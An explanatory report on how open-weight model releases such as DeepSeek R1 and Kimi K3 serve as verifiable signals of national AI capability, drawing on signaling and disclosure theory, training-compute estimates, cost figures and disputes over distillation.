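# Open release as a public signal of national AI capability

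## What an open release makes public, and to whom

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own computers. A company that publishes one lets outsiders, including rival governments, measure what it can do and learn something about the state of AI in the company's country. The subject comes up mostly between the United States and China, because several of the strongest Chinese companies publish their models, while the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic only sell access to their leading ones. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek published R1, which came close to the best American models of the day, and many people in Washington and on Wall Street took it as news about China's AI capability. They did so again in July 2026 with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. How much a rival can reliably infer from such a release depends first on what the company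 has published.

### Weights and degrees of access

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. The function's own numbers, which it uses in these calculations, are its weights, also called parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Nearly everything the developer has paid for ends up in the weights, so anyone who has them and a fairly short program to run them has the model.

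*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open models, describes release as a gradient. Unreleased models are at one end, available only inside a laboratory or to a few partners it has chosen. Closed models are further along. Customers query them through an app or a programming interface (API), but the developer keeps the weights and can log queries, refuse some of them, and change or withdraw the model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because people who have a copy can run it privately as often as they like and alter it. Many people reserve "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Meinhardt and colleagues call such releases uncommon.

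The same model can move along this gradient within weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined its hacking capabilities. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran the closed American models in the same comparison with the safeguards switched off, which outsiders can hardly do without the developer's help. A government can hope for such help from domestic companies, but it may have only a customer's access to a foreign company's model until the weights are released.

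### What comes with the weights, and what does not

Kimi K3 is an example of a fairly full release, in which the weights are public. On launch day Fortune (2026) reported 2.7 trillion of them, while the model card, a descriptive page that Moonshot published with the files as *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has the files can count them, but at four bits each they fill about 1.4 terabytes, so in practice "anyone" means people with access to a rack of expensive servers.

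Moonshot AI's licence lets people use, modify and resell Kimi K3 free of charge, with conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement before using it commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition covers internal use, so a foreign intelligence agency or a competing laboratory can study the model without asking or telling Moonshot.

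Developers usually include a technical report on the model's design and training. Moonshot also published some of the software it built around Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists fast routines for one of the model's core operations, a library for moving data between processors, and tools for running AI agents at scale.

Finally, an open release makes public the developer's own test scores. Moonshot's card lists dozens, alongside scores for American and Chinese competitors. At least three of the tests are Moonshot's own, though the card labels only two as in-house. In many of the coding tests, the models ran in different "harnesses", the software that lets a model issue commands and use tools, and a model's harness can affect its score. Moonshot lists the harnesses in its footnotes, and adds that on one long coding test Anthropic's Claude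 Fable 5 fell back to a substitute on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its result. Even with these detailed footnotes, the scores are a seller's account of its product. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that when CAISI ran its own tests, it found that many leading models performed differently from their developers' figures.

The omissions mostly concern how Moonshot built the model. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Kimi K3 lists the size of the training data, and how Moonshot collected it, as undisclosed. Such omissions are normal. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents behind 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than ten. Of these 27, 23 gave the size of the training data, but only two gave its mix of languages, and none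 gave its mix of subjects or provided the training code. Three successive DeepSeek releases met six criteria each, and the next three met five, four and three. The criteria are strict, and a developer who reports hours of computing without enough detail gets no credit, so a release with a low score can still contain useful information. Still, DeepSeek's documents have come to meet fewer of the criteria over the same years in which outsiders grew more interested in how DeepSeek works.

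Chinese companies are not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI developers on a hundred points of disclosure. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American company Meta, which the index describes as three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30, compared with about 41 for all thirteen. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Training on test questions tends to make a model look more capable than it is.

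Total spending and failed experiments stay private too. The best-known cost figure in the field comes from the technical report on DeepSeek V3, the model DeepSeek released a month before R1. DeepSeek (2024) estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour, and noted that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. A rival who wants to know what it takes to build a laboratory like DeepSeek needs the total, which the report does not give.

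### Who reads a release

CAISI has a mandate to assess American and "adversary" AI systems and "the state of international AI competition". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out this mandate in June 2025, when it announced that the US AI Safety Institute would be remade as CAISI. The body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same body, with the same task, under a newer name, but the body's assessments of Chinese models carry the name CAISI.

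Intelligence analysts work on the same question and can compare a release with secret sources. Defense One reported in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) that the intelligence community's public threat assessment for that year called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. Members of Congress also read releases, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a long report on Chinese open-weight models in November, with a classified annex.

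Outside government, research groups such as Epoch AI track how far open models trail closed ones (*Open-weight models*). This differs from comparing China with the United States, because American companies also publish some models and Chinese companies also keep some closed. Investors want to know whether a cheaper competitor threatens the firms they own, so *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) reports prices alongside test scores and notes that Kimi K3, unlike R1, did not sell at a discount.

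Competing laboratories probably benefit most from a release, since they can build with it. Kimi K3 uses a variant of Multi-head Latent Attention, a memory-saving technique, in 24 of its 93 layers. DeepSeek developed the original technique and described it in public papers, which American engineers can also read.

### From a company to a country

The day after Kimi K3's launch, the American outlet Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also opens with the country's strides before turning to the company. Why should a product from one start-up, Moonshot, count as evidence about a nation of 1.4 billion people?

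There are decent reasons to treat one company's model as a sign of national capability. A model at this level requires advanced chips, electricity, capital and many experienced engineers. A company gets much of this from its own country, where domestic competitors can get it too. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, so a strong model from any Chinese company bears on whether the restrictions work. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, made this connection with R1, writing that a cheap model close to the American best raised the question of whether China was closing the gap despite the controls. A single company's model also supports the narrow inference that if Moonshot has a model of a given strength, China has one.

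An open release is weaker evidence about a country's capability than about the company's, because the company may be an outlier. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, some keen analysts had been following DeepSeek before R1, but its success was unexpected in the wider American debate. A reader who had only R1 to go on could not have told whether the next-best Chinese laboratory was one month or two years behind DeepSeek. A strong model also does not show what a country could do alone. DeepSeek trained V3 on American-designed Nvidia chips, and the House committee holds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

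Releasing a model is also a business decision. Companies do it to win standing among researchers and attract outside developers, and some do it because their competitors have. That decision can change while a company's skill stays the same. The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, was among China's loudest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Anyone judging Chinese AI by the models they could download would have counted Baidu as a new major developer that month, though it had been building models all along.

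Sources disagree about how far the Chinese state directs open releases. The House committee calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy", backed by state policy and capital. But in a July 2026 speech Xi Jinping called for openness and also for AI to stay secure and controllable, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance the two. Meinhardt and colleagues take a middle position, that state support has mattered a good deal but is not the only cause. Companies can receive state money and encouragement and still choose for themselves what to publish and when, and the committee's finding, as worded, does not rule that out. On present evidence it is safer to treat the timing of a release as the company's choice.

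Counting the companies close behind the best model helps guard against the outlier problem. CAISI did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model it had tested earlier. Yet CAISI also wrote that the release "signals growing depth in the PRC's AI sector", because more Chinese companies were now working at the domestic frontier. Kimi K2 Thinking drew far less public attention than R1, with a tenth as many downloads in its first month.

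Several strong companies give a rival better evidence that a country's AI capability will last than a single top score does. A lone laboratory can lose its key people or stop publishing. When several companies reach about the same level, their success more likely comes from conditions they share, and those conditions will probably last. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models. That count needs some discounting because these companies learn from one another's releases, as Moonshot did from DeepSeek, so their successes are not independent evidence. The count also leaves out any company that publishes nothing.

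### The main releases

- DeepSeek V3, December 2024.
- DeepSeek R1, January 2025. A "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.
- Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI), 6 November 2025.
- DeepSeek V4, the first half of 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and was out by the middle of June, when The Cipher Brief discussed it.
- GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026. Its developer is Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI.
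- Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), 16 July 2026 as a service; weights on 27 July.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), 23 October 2026 as a service, a date Willison (2026) gives in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training, and promised the weights by 4 November. They were out by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

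## Why released weights are hard to fake, and what silence means

An AI company and its government both gain from looking strong, so a rival has good reason to distrust what either says about a new model. Economists have studied two ways to overcome this kind of distrust. A company can send a costly signal by doing something that would not be worthwhile if its claim were false. Or it can provide evidence that others can check, which is called verifiable disclosure. Published weights are persuasive mostly as verifiable disclosure.

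### Costly signals

The standard example of a costly signal is a degree. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analysed it as a way for workers to show employers an ability that employers cannot see. The signal works only if the degree costs able people less, which the lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) state as a negative correlation between cost and productivity. Suppose employers pay 2 to people with a degree and 1 to everyone else, and the effort of getting the degree is equivalent to losing 0.5 in pay for an able person and 1.5 for a less able person. With the degree, the able person ends up with 1.5 and the less able person with 0.5. Either would have 1 without it, so only the able person gets the degree. Employers can then trust it as a sign of ability, even if nobody learned anything useful while getting it.

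Fearon (1997) applied the idea to states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie their hands with a public threat or promise, which costs them only if they fail to follow through and their own public punishes them. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added costs that a state will bear later whatever it does, and costs that it bears now but can partly recover by keeping its word. CSET applied all four mechanisms to AI in a 2023 brief, with companies' releases of language models as one case, and cautioned that companies may see the costs differently from governments.

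Fearon was writing about interests, meaning what a state wants and how much it will risk to get it. Some of what AI companies do fits this well. On the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service, Willison (2026) noted in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that the company had promised to release the weights by a fixed date. Breaking that promise would have lost Moonshot goodwill among developers, so it had tied its hands. But the promise was evidence of Moonshot's intentions, and a rival government mostly wants to know what Moonshot can do.

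Giving weights away fits Spence's condition badly, because the condition requires a signal of ability to cost less for more capable senders. Training a strong model probably does cost a skilled laboratory less than a clumsy one. But publishing the model costs a better laboratory more, because it gives up more sales by letting others run the model for free. If cost were the only reason to believe in a release, a mediocre laboratory could afford one more easily than an excellent one.

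### Verifiable disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers whose statements buyers can easily check after the sale. For example, if a seller states a diamond's weight in writing, the buyer can weigh it. Buyers can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world in this way, because nobody has settled what "best" means. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can be as vague as he likes, or say nothing, but can never say anything false.

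Published weights resemble the diamond because a rival can inspect them directly. It can run the files on its own machines and test them on any task, as CAISI does with Chinese models, without trusting the company or working out what the release cost. The claim to have "the most capable open model in the world" is closer to the doctor's claim, at least until people agree on which tests to use. Verifiable disclosure therefore better explains why a release is convincing, but it covers only what a tester can get out of the files. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3, for example, is not in the weights, so anyone who accepts it is still relying on DeepSeek's word.

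### From a boast to a download

A company can make its claim in several ways, which leave a rival with very different amounts to check:

| What the company offers | What a rival can check | What the rival must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A boast or a table of scores | Whether the claims are consistent | That the results are real, and that worse ones are not missing |
| A staged demonstration | That some system produced this output at least once | Who chose the task, how many attempts failed, whether people helped |
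| A paid service | The answers to its own questions | Which model is answering, and whether it is the same one each time |
| Downloadable weights | Anything the files can do, as often as it likes | How the company made them, what they cost, what else it has |

Boasts about a model often come before its weights. On 18 July 2026, nine days before anyone could download Kimi K3, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described the model's overall intelligence as close to that of the leading closed models. A table of scores is more specific, but the company chooses which tests go into it. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Readers can reasonably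 treat a developer's benchmark table the same way. Once the weights are out, a rival can also run the missing tests.

Outsiders can test a model through a hosted service, but they cannot see which model produces the answers. In September 2024 the start-up OthersideAI announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world and published weights for it. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the published model did worse than Meta's existing Llama 3.1 70B, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). The company's chief executive, Matt Shumer, blamed a faulty upload and gave selected testers access to a private service. The results there were better, though still short of the original claims, as VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reported.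 Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model it had tested. The service let Shumer maintain his claim for a few days, but users then found signs that it was sometimes passing questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. A fresh set of weights again did worse than the private service, and by early October Shumer had conceded that the model did not reach the scores he had announced.

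Much larger companies have shown one model and released another. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick placed high on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena then said that Meta had customised the ranked version to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that would score near the top (quoted in Willison, 2025). Outsiders could measure the difference only because they had the released version.

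A service can also make a model look worse than it is. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis ran one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, through several hosting companies and got considerably different scores on the same mathematics test. A government that hosts a model itself can make the same mistakes as those companies, so a poor result from a single tester may reflect the set-up rather than the model. Several testers with the same files can compare results to find out whether it does.

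### The least a country can do

The inference from a release to a country's capability has four premises:

1. The files that outsiders test are the files the company published.
2. These files reach some level of performance, *c*, on tests that the developer could not have trained on.
3. A company in the country produced them.
4. If a company in a country can do something, the country can do it.

The country can therefore do at least *c*. The first premise is very safe for a popular model, because thousands of people have copies and can compare them. The fourth premise holds even if the company is an outlier.

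The second premise depends on the tests. Jim Fan, a researcher at NVIDIA, said at the time of the Reflection affair that a developer could easily inflate its scores on well-known benchmarks by training on reworded versions of the questions. He recommended LMArena's blind voting as one of the more reliable alternatives, but seven months later Meta's tuned Maverick did very well there. A developer that releases its weights can still game a published test, but a rival with the weights can write new questions and test the model on them privately, so that the developer never sees them.

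The third premise can also fail, since a company could take another firm's open model, retrain it slightly and rename it. Kimi K3 is unlikely to be such a copy, because it was larger than any earlier open model. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, is a more serious problem. If Moonshot or DeepSeek learned a lot from American models this way, their weights still work as well as the tests indicate, but they show only what the companies can do with access to American models. A rival deciding whether to cut off that access needs to distinguish this from what the companies could do without it.

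The premises cover only the released model, not any others the company or its competitors may have. The release therefore sets a lower bound on the country's capability but no upper bound. A developer can easily look weaker than it is by publishing a smaller or older model and keeping its best one private, but it can hardly publish weights with capabilities it is unable to produce. Testers may also miss some of what a model can do, which is another reason to treat *c* as a minimum.

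A minimum for a country's capability also gives a maximum for its capability lag, the time by which its models trail another country's. If American companies reached level *c* in January and a Chinese company publishes a model at that level in July, China took at most six months longer to get there. The lag is shorter if the Chinese company had the model before July.

### Updating an estimate

Test results are noisy and the premises are uncertain, so in practice an analyst works with probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the probability they gave each possible lag before the release by the chance of seeing the test result if that lag were the true one, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. As a purely hypothetical example, suppose an American analyst thinks China is 3, 9 or 15 months behind, and a new Chinese model then scores close to the best American ones on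 a private test.

| Lag | Probability before | Chance of this result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 9 months | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 15 months | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.275, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The analyst's expected lag drops from 9.6 months to about 5.8. A lag of 15 months keeps some probability because the model might have done well by luck, or because it was unusually well suited to this test.

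The size of the change depends on how much more likely the result is under a short lag than under a long one. Here it is sixteen times as likely with a lag of 3 months as with one of 15. If the test had been public, even a company far behind could have trained for it, and the chances of the same score might have been 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The score would then leave the probabilities at 32%, 50% and 18%, and the expected lag would fall only to about 8.2 months. If every company would make the same boast however far behind it was, the boast would not change the probabilities at all. Milgrom calls such news neutral.

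The analyst in the example gave zero probability to China being level or ahead, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. The same limitation affects real estimates, so an analyst who believes that Chinese companies may be keeping stronger models back has to include that possibility from the start.

### When silence would mean weakness

If releasing a good model makes a country look strong, then under certain conditions observers can correctly conclude that a country that releases nothing has nothing good to release. Grossman gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller isn't allowed to lie, but he can say nothing. If a box held three apples, he would gain by saying "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty.

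The same reasoning applies to laboratories. Imagine four, whose best models deserve ratings of 60, 50, 20 and 10. Everyone knows that each laboratory has a model, and publishing is free. If all four stay silent, outsiders can only rate each at the average, 35. The best laboratory therefore publishes to get its 60. The average of the other three is now about 27, so the laboratory with 50 publishes as well. That leaves two with an average of 15, and the one with 20 publishes. Only the weakest has no reason to publish, and outsiders can identify it because it is the only one still silent. Economists call this unraveling. Harbaugh and To (2005) summarise the standard result that a sender has to disclose even mediocre or bad news, because others will otherwise assume something worse. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

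He also notes that the result holds only if the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI laboratory can currently check such a statement.

### Why silence says little about AI

Publishing weights also has a cost. Verrecchia showed in 1983, as restated in Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), that when disclosure has a fixed cost, managers disclose only news above a threshold, and that a higher cost raises the threshold. Suppose publishing costs each of the four laboratories 12 points. The top two still publish, for a net 48 and 38. The laboratory with 20 would net only 8, less than if it stayed silent and outsiders mistook it for the weakest, so it doesn't publish. Outsiders can no longer tell the two silent laboratories apart and give each 15. Christina Zhu's lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper add that the cost may fall over time,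 lowering the threshold, which can explain delayed disclosure. Similarly, an AI company might wait to publish a model until it has a better one to sell.

Outsiders may also not know whether a laboratory has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that managers withhold even information that would not change their firm's earnings because investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Suppose a laboratory's next model is equally likely to deserve a rating of 60 or 20, and outsiders think it equally likely that training has finished or is still under way. A laboratory that has finished and got 60 publishes. If there is no release, outsiders should expect about 33, because the laboratory may still be training. A laboratory that has finished and got 20 therefore does better by saying nothing.

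Even so, silence is bad news on average in both models. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) studies both obstacles, and in each case managers disclose only when the news is good enough. A rival who followed these models would expect the silent laboratories to be the weaker ones, but would not know exactly how weak.

That expectation can be badly wrong if the strongest laboratory has the most to lose by publishing. In the example of the four laboratories, if the best one would lose 55 points because it makes its money selling access to its model, and the others would still lose 12, only the second best publishes and the other three stay silent. A rival who takes silence for weakness would rank the best laboratory below the second best, and a rival who assigns each silent laboratory the average of the silent group would rate the best at 30 instead of 60.

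OpenAI and Anthropic are in roughly this position, though a foreign government can at least test the models they sell access to. Security concerns can also discourage release, since nobody can recall weights after publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that countries may come to encourage open release up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. Under such a policy, a laboratory might stop publishing because its models had become too capable. A laboratory might also stay silent for reasons unrelated to money or security. Harbaugh and To find that a sender already expected to be strong may withhold good news for fear of looking too eager.

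A government would find it very hard to prove that it had nothing better in reserve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries about powerful AI. The United States would need to show, among other things, that it had no highly capable systems that other countries did not know about. The paper suggests this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, to rule out secret data centres.

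## What the weights and technical report reveal about how a model was built

A rival can learn roughly what a released model can do by testing it. To judge whether the company could build another like it, or build one without foreign help, the rival also needs to know how much computing the company used, whose chips it used, and how much it borrowed from other companies' models. Analysts can find some of this in the published files and calculate more from the technical report. For the rest, they depend on companies and officials who have a stake in the answer.

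### What the files show directly

Developers publish weights with a short configuration file that lists the model's parts so that software can assemble them. Most of Kimi K3's weights belong to "experts", blocks of the network that specialise during training. Nearly every layer has 896 experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Because of this design, called a mixture of experts, Moonshot AI gives two sizes for Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active parameters, those used for any single token. The total determines how much memory a model needs, while the active count largely determines how much arithmetic it takes to train and run.

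When a model is available only as a paid service, outsiders have to estimate its total and active parameter counts. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before the weights came out, estimated that Kimi K3 had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates total size from how many obscure facts a model gets right, but its estimates for four Kimi models with a trillion parameters each ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion.

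The configuration can also show where a design came from. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used Kimi K3's configuration to sort the model's 93 layers by how they handle earlier text. Of these, 69 keep a running memory of fixed size, a technique Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24, which are every fourth layer and the last, attend to all the earlier tokens. Moonshot had used the same pattern in Kimi Linear, an experimental 2025 model with one fifty-eighth as many parameters. Moonshot evidently tried its design on a small model first and then succeeded in scaling it up, which is good evidence that it has its own research programme.

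Finally, the files show how many bits each weight takes up. Shorter numbers need less memory and let chips calculate faster. DeepSeek published V3 in an eight-bit format, which fits its account of doing most of the training arithmetic in eight bits. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in a four-bit format and, according to its model card, began training for that format only after pretraining. Readers could not have learned this from the files alone, because a developer can also shorten the numbers after training.

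### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training a model. Analysts usually estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from three matrix calculations per token, each of which needs one multiplication and one addition per active weight. One calculation produces the model's prediction. The other two work out how the error in that prediction depends on the layer's inputs and on its weights, so that training can adjust the weights.

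For V3, DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The true total is somewhat higher because the formula leaves out all training after the first stage and the computation used to compare tokens with one another.

DeepSeek also reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which allows a cross-check. The total is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The chip, Nvidia's H800, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at roughly a third of their 16-bit peak, or a sixth of their eight-bit peak, which is twice as high.

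These are ordinary speeds, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth as many hours, each chip would have needed to do 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than an H800 can do in either format. But the check would miss a false report that changed the token count and the hours by the same proportion, such as by halving both, because the calculated speed would be the same.

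| Input | Figure for V3 | How an outsider can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | By counting them in the files |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | By adding up the parts that the configuration assigns to each token |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | Only from DeepSeek |
| Chip time | 2.788 million GPU-hours | Only from DeepSeek, though the implied speed is plausible |
| Type of chip | Nvidia H800 | Only from DeepSeek, with some support from the model's design |

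The same formula works for other models whose developers report the size of the training data. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Kimi K2 took slightly less compute than training V3, even though Kimi K2 has about 50% more total parameters.

The Kimi K3 model card doesn't give the number of training tokens. Each trillion tokens would have required about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion again, which is only a guess, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The same guess combined with the pre-release estimate of 50 billion active parameters would have given less than half of that.

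Moonshot AI also claims that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, meaning that it gets more capability from the same compute. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the weights, because the claim rests on a comparison of training runs that only Moonshot has seen. But they can test some of the ideas behind it, such as Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes an earlier Moonshot experiment in which a model with Attention Residuals matched a conventional one while using 20% less training compute. Moonshot has published the method, so other laboratories can repeat such an experiment on small models.

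### What DeepSeek's cost figures cover

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and all later training for $10,000. DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so the figure is what the chip time would cost to rent at that price, not what the company paid. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, salaries, and the cost of collecting data.

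In September 2025, the journal Nature published a version of DeepSeek's R1 paper that added a training cost of $294,000. R1 is V3's base model with further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the approaches that worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, a forerunner trained by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours on R1. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or just under $295,000 at $2 an hour, and more than two thirds of it is for R1-Zero. This excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

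American developers' costs look far higher. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for the compute behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and cautions that DeepSeek's figures are mostly self-reported. But the weights explain part of the difference. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, because it is not a mixture of experts. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so the parameter count leaves a roughly threefold difference in cost unexplained. DeepSeek's eight-bit arithmetic and different assumptions about the price of chip time could plausibly account for the rest.

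Other estimates of V3's cost are much higher, ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The top of that range is hard to believe for the final training run alone. At $2 an hour, $200 million would pay for 100 million GPU-hours, 36 times what DeepSeek reported. The chips would have had to run at about 1% of their 16-bit peak to take that long on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek could also have hidden most of its training data, but it is much more likely that the high estimates include costs beyond the final run, such as chips, staff and experiments. In that case, DeepSeek's figure and the higher estimates can both be roughly right.

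Critics have also questioned which chips DeepSeek had. American officials suspected it of holding H100s, a more powerful chip that the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed DeepSeek's H800s arrived before American restrictions covered them. DeepSeek disclosed in its Nature paper that it had also used A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for pilot work on a smaller model. None of this shows how many chips DeepSeek owns, because a company could train V3 on 2,048 H800s and use many thousands of other chips for research.

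The cost figures support only the conclusion that a team with the chips, data and experience already in place can do a final training run of V3's size quite cheaply.

### How much came from American models

A compute estimate cannot show how much a developer learned from its competitors' models. Distillation can save a great deal of work, because the weaker model learns from the answers of a model that another company spent heavily to build. Technical reports often mention distillation without implying anything improper. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had improved V3's reasoning by distilling one of its own R1-series models, which revealed that it had such a model a month before it published R1. Moonshot AI trained separate specialist versions of Kimi K3 and distilled them into the final one.

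American companies object when competitors do this with their models without permission. In January 2025, news reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek denied in its exchanges with Nature's referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by AI. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure the denial was true. He found it plausible, though, because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe and the results suggested that it works well enough without OpenAI's outputs. The laboratories could do this because DeepSeek had published its method, but their results don't prove that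 DeepSeek didn't copy OpenAI's reasoning.

DeepSeek's admission about web text also explains why a model's resemblance to ChatGPT is weak evidence that its developer copied ChatGPT deliberately. If a Chinese model sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, its developer may have queried ChatGPT on purpose, or may only have collected web pages where other people had posted ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders with the weights can measure the resemblance precisely and still not know which happened.

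The company that runs the copied model has better evidence, because it can see who sends the queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical data, and said that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Some of the prompts had little use except to produce training data. For example, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind completed answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

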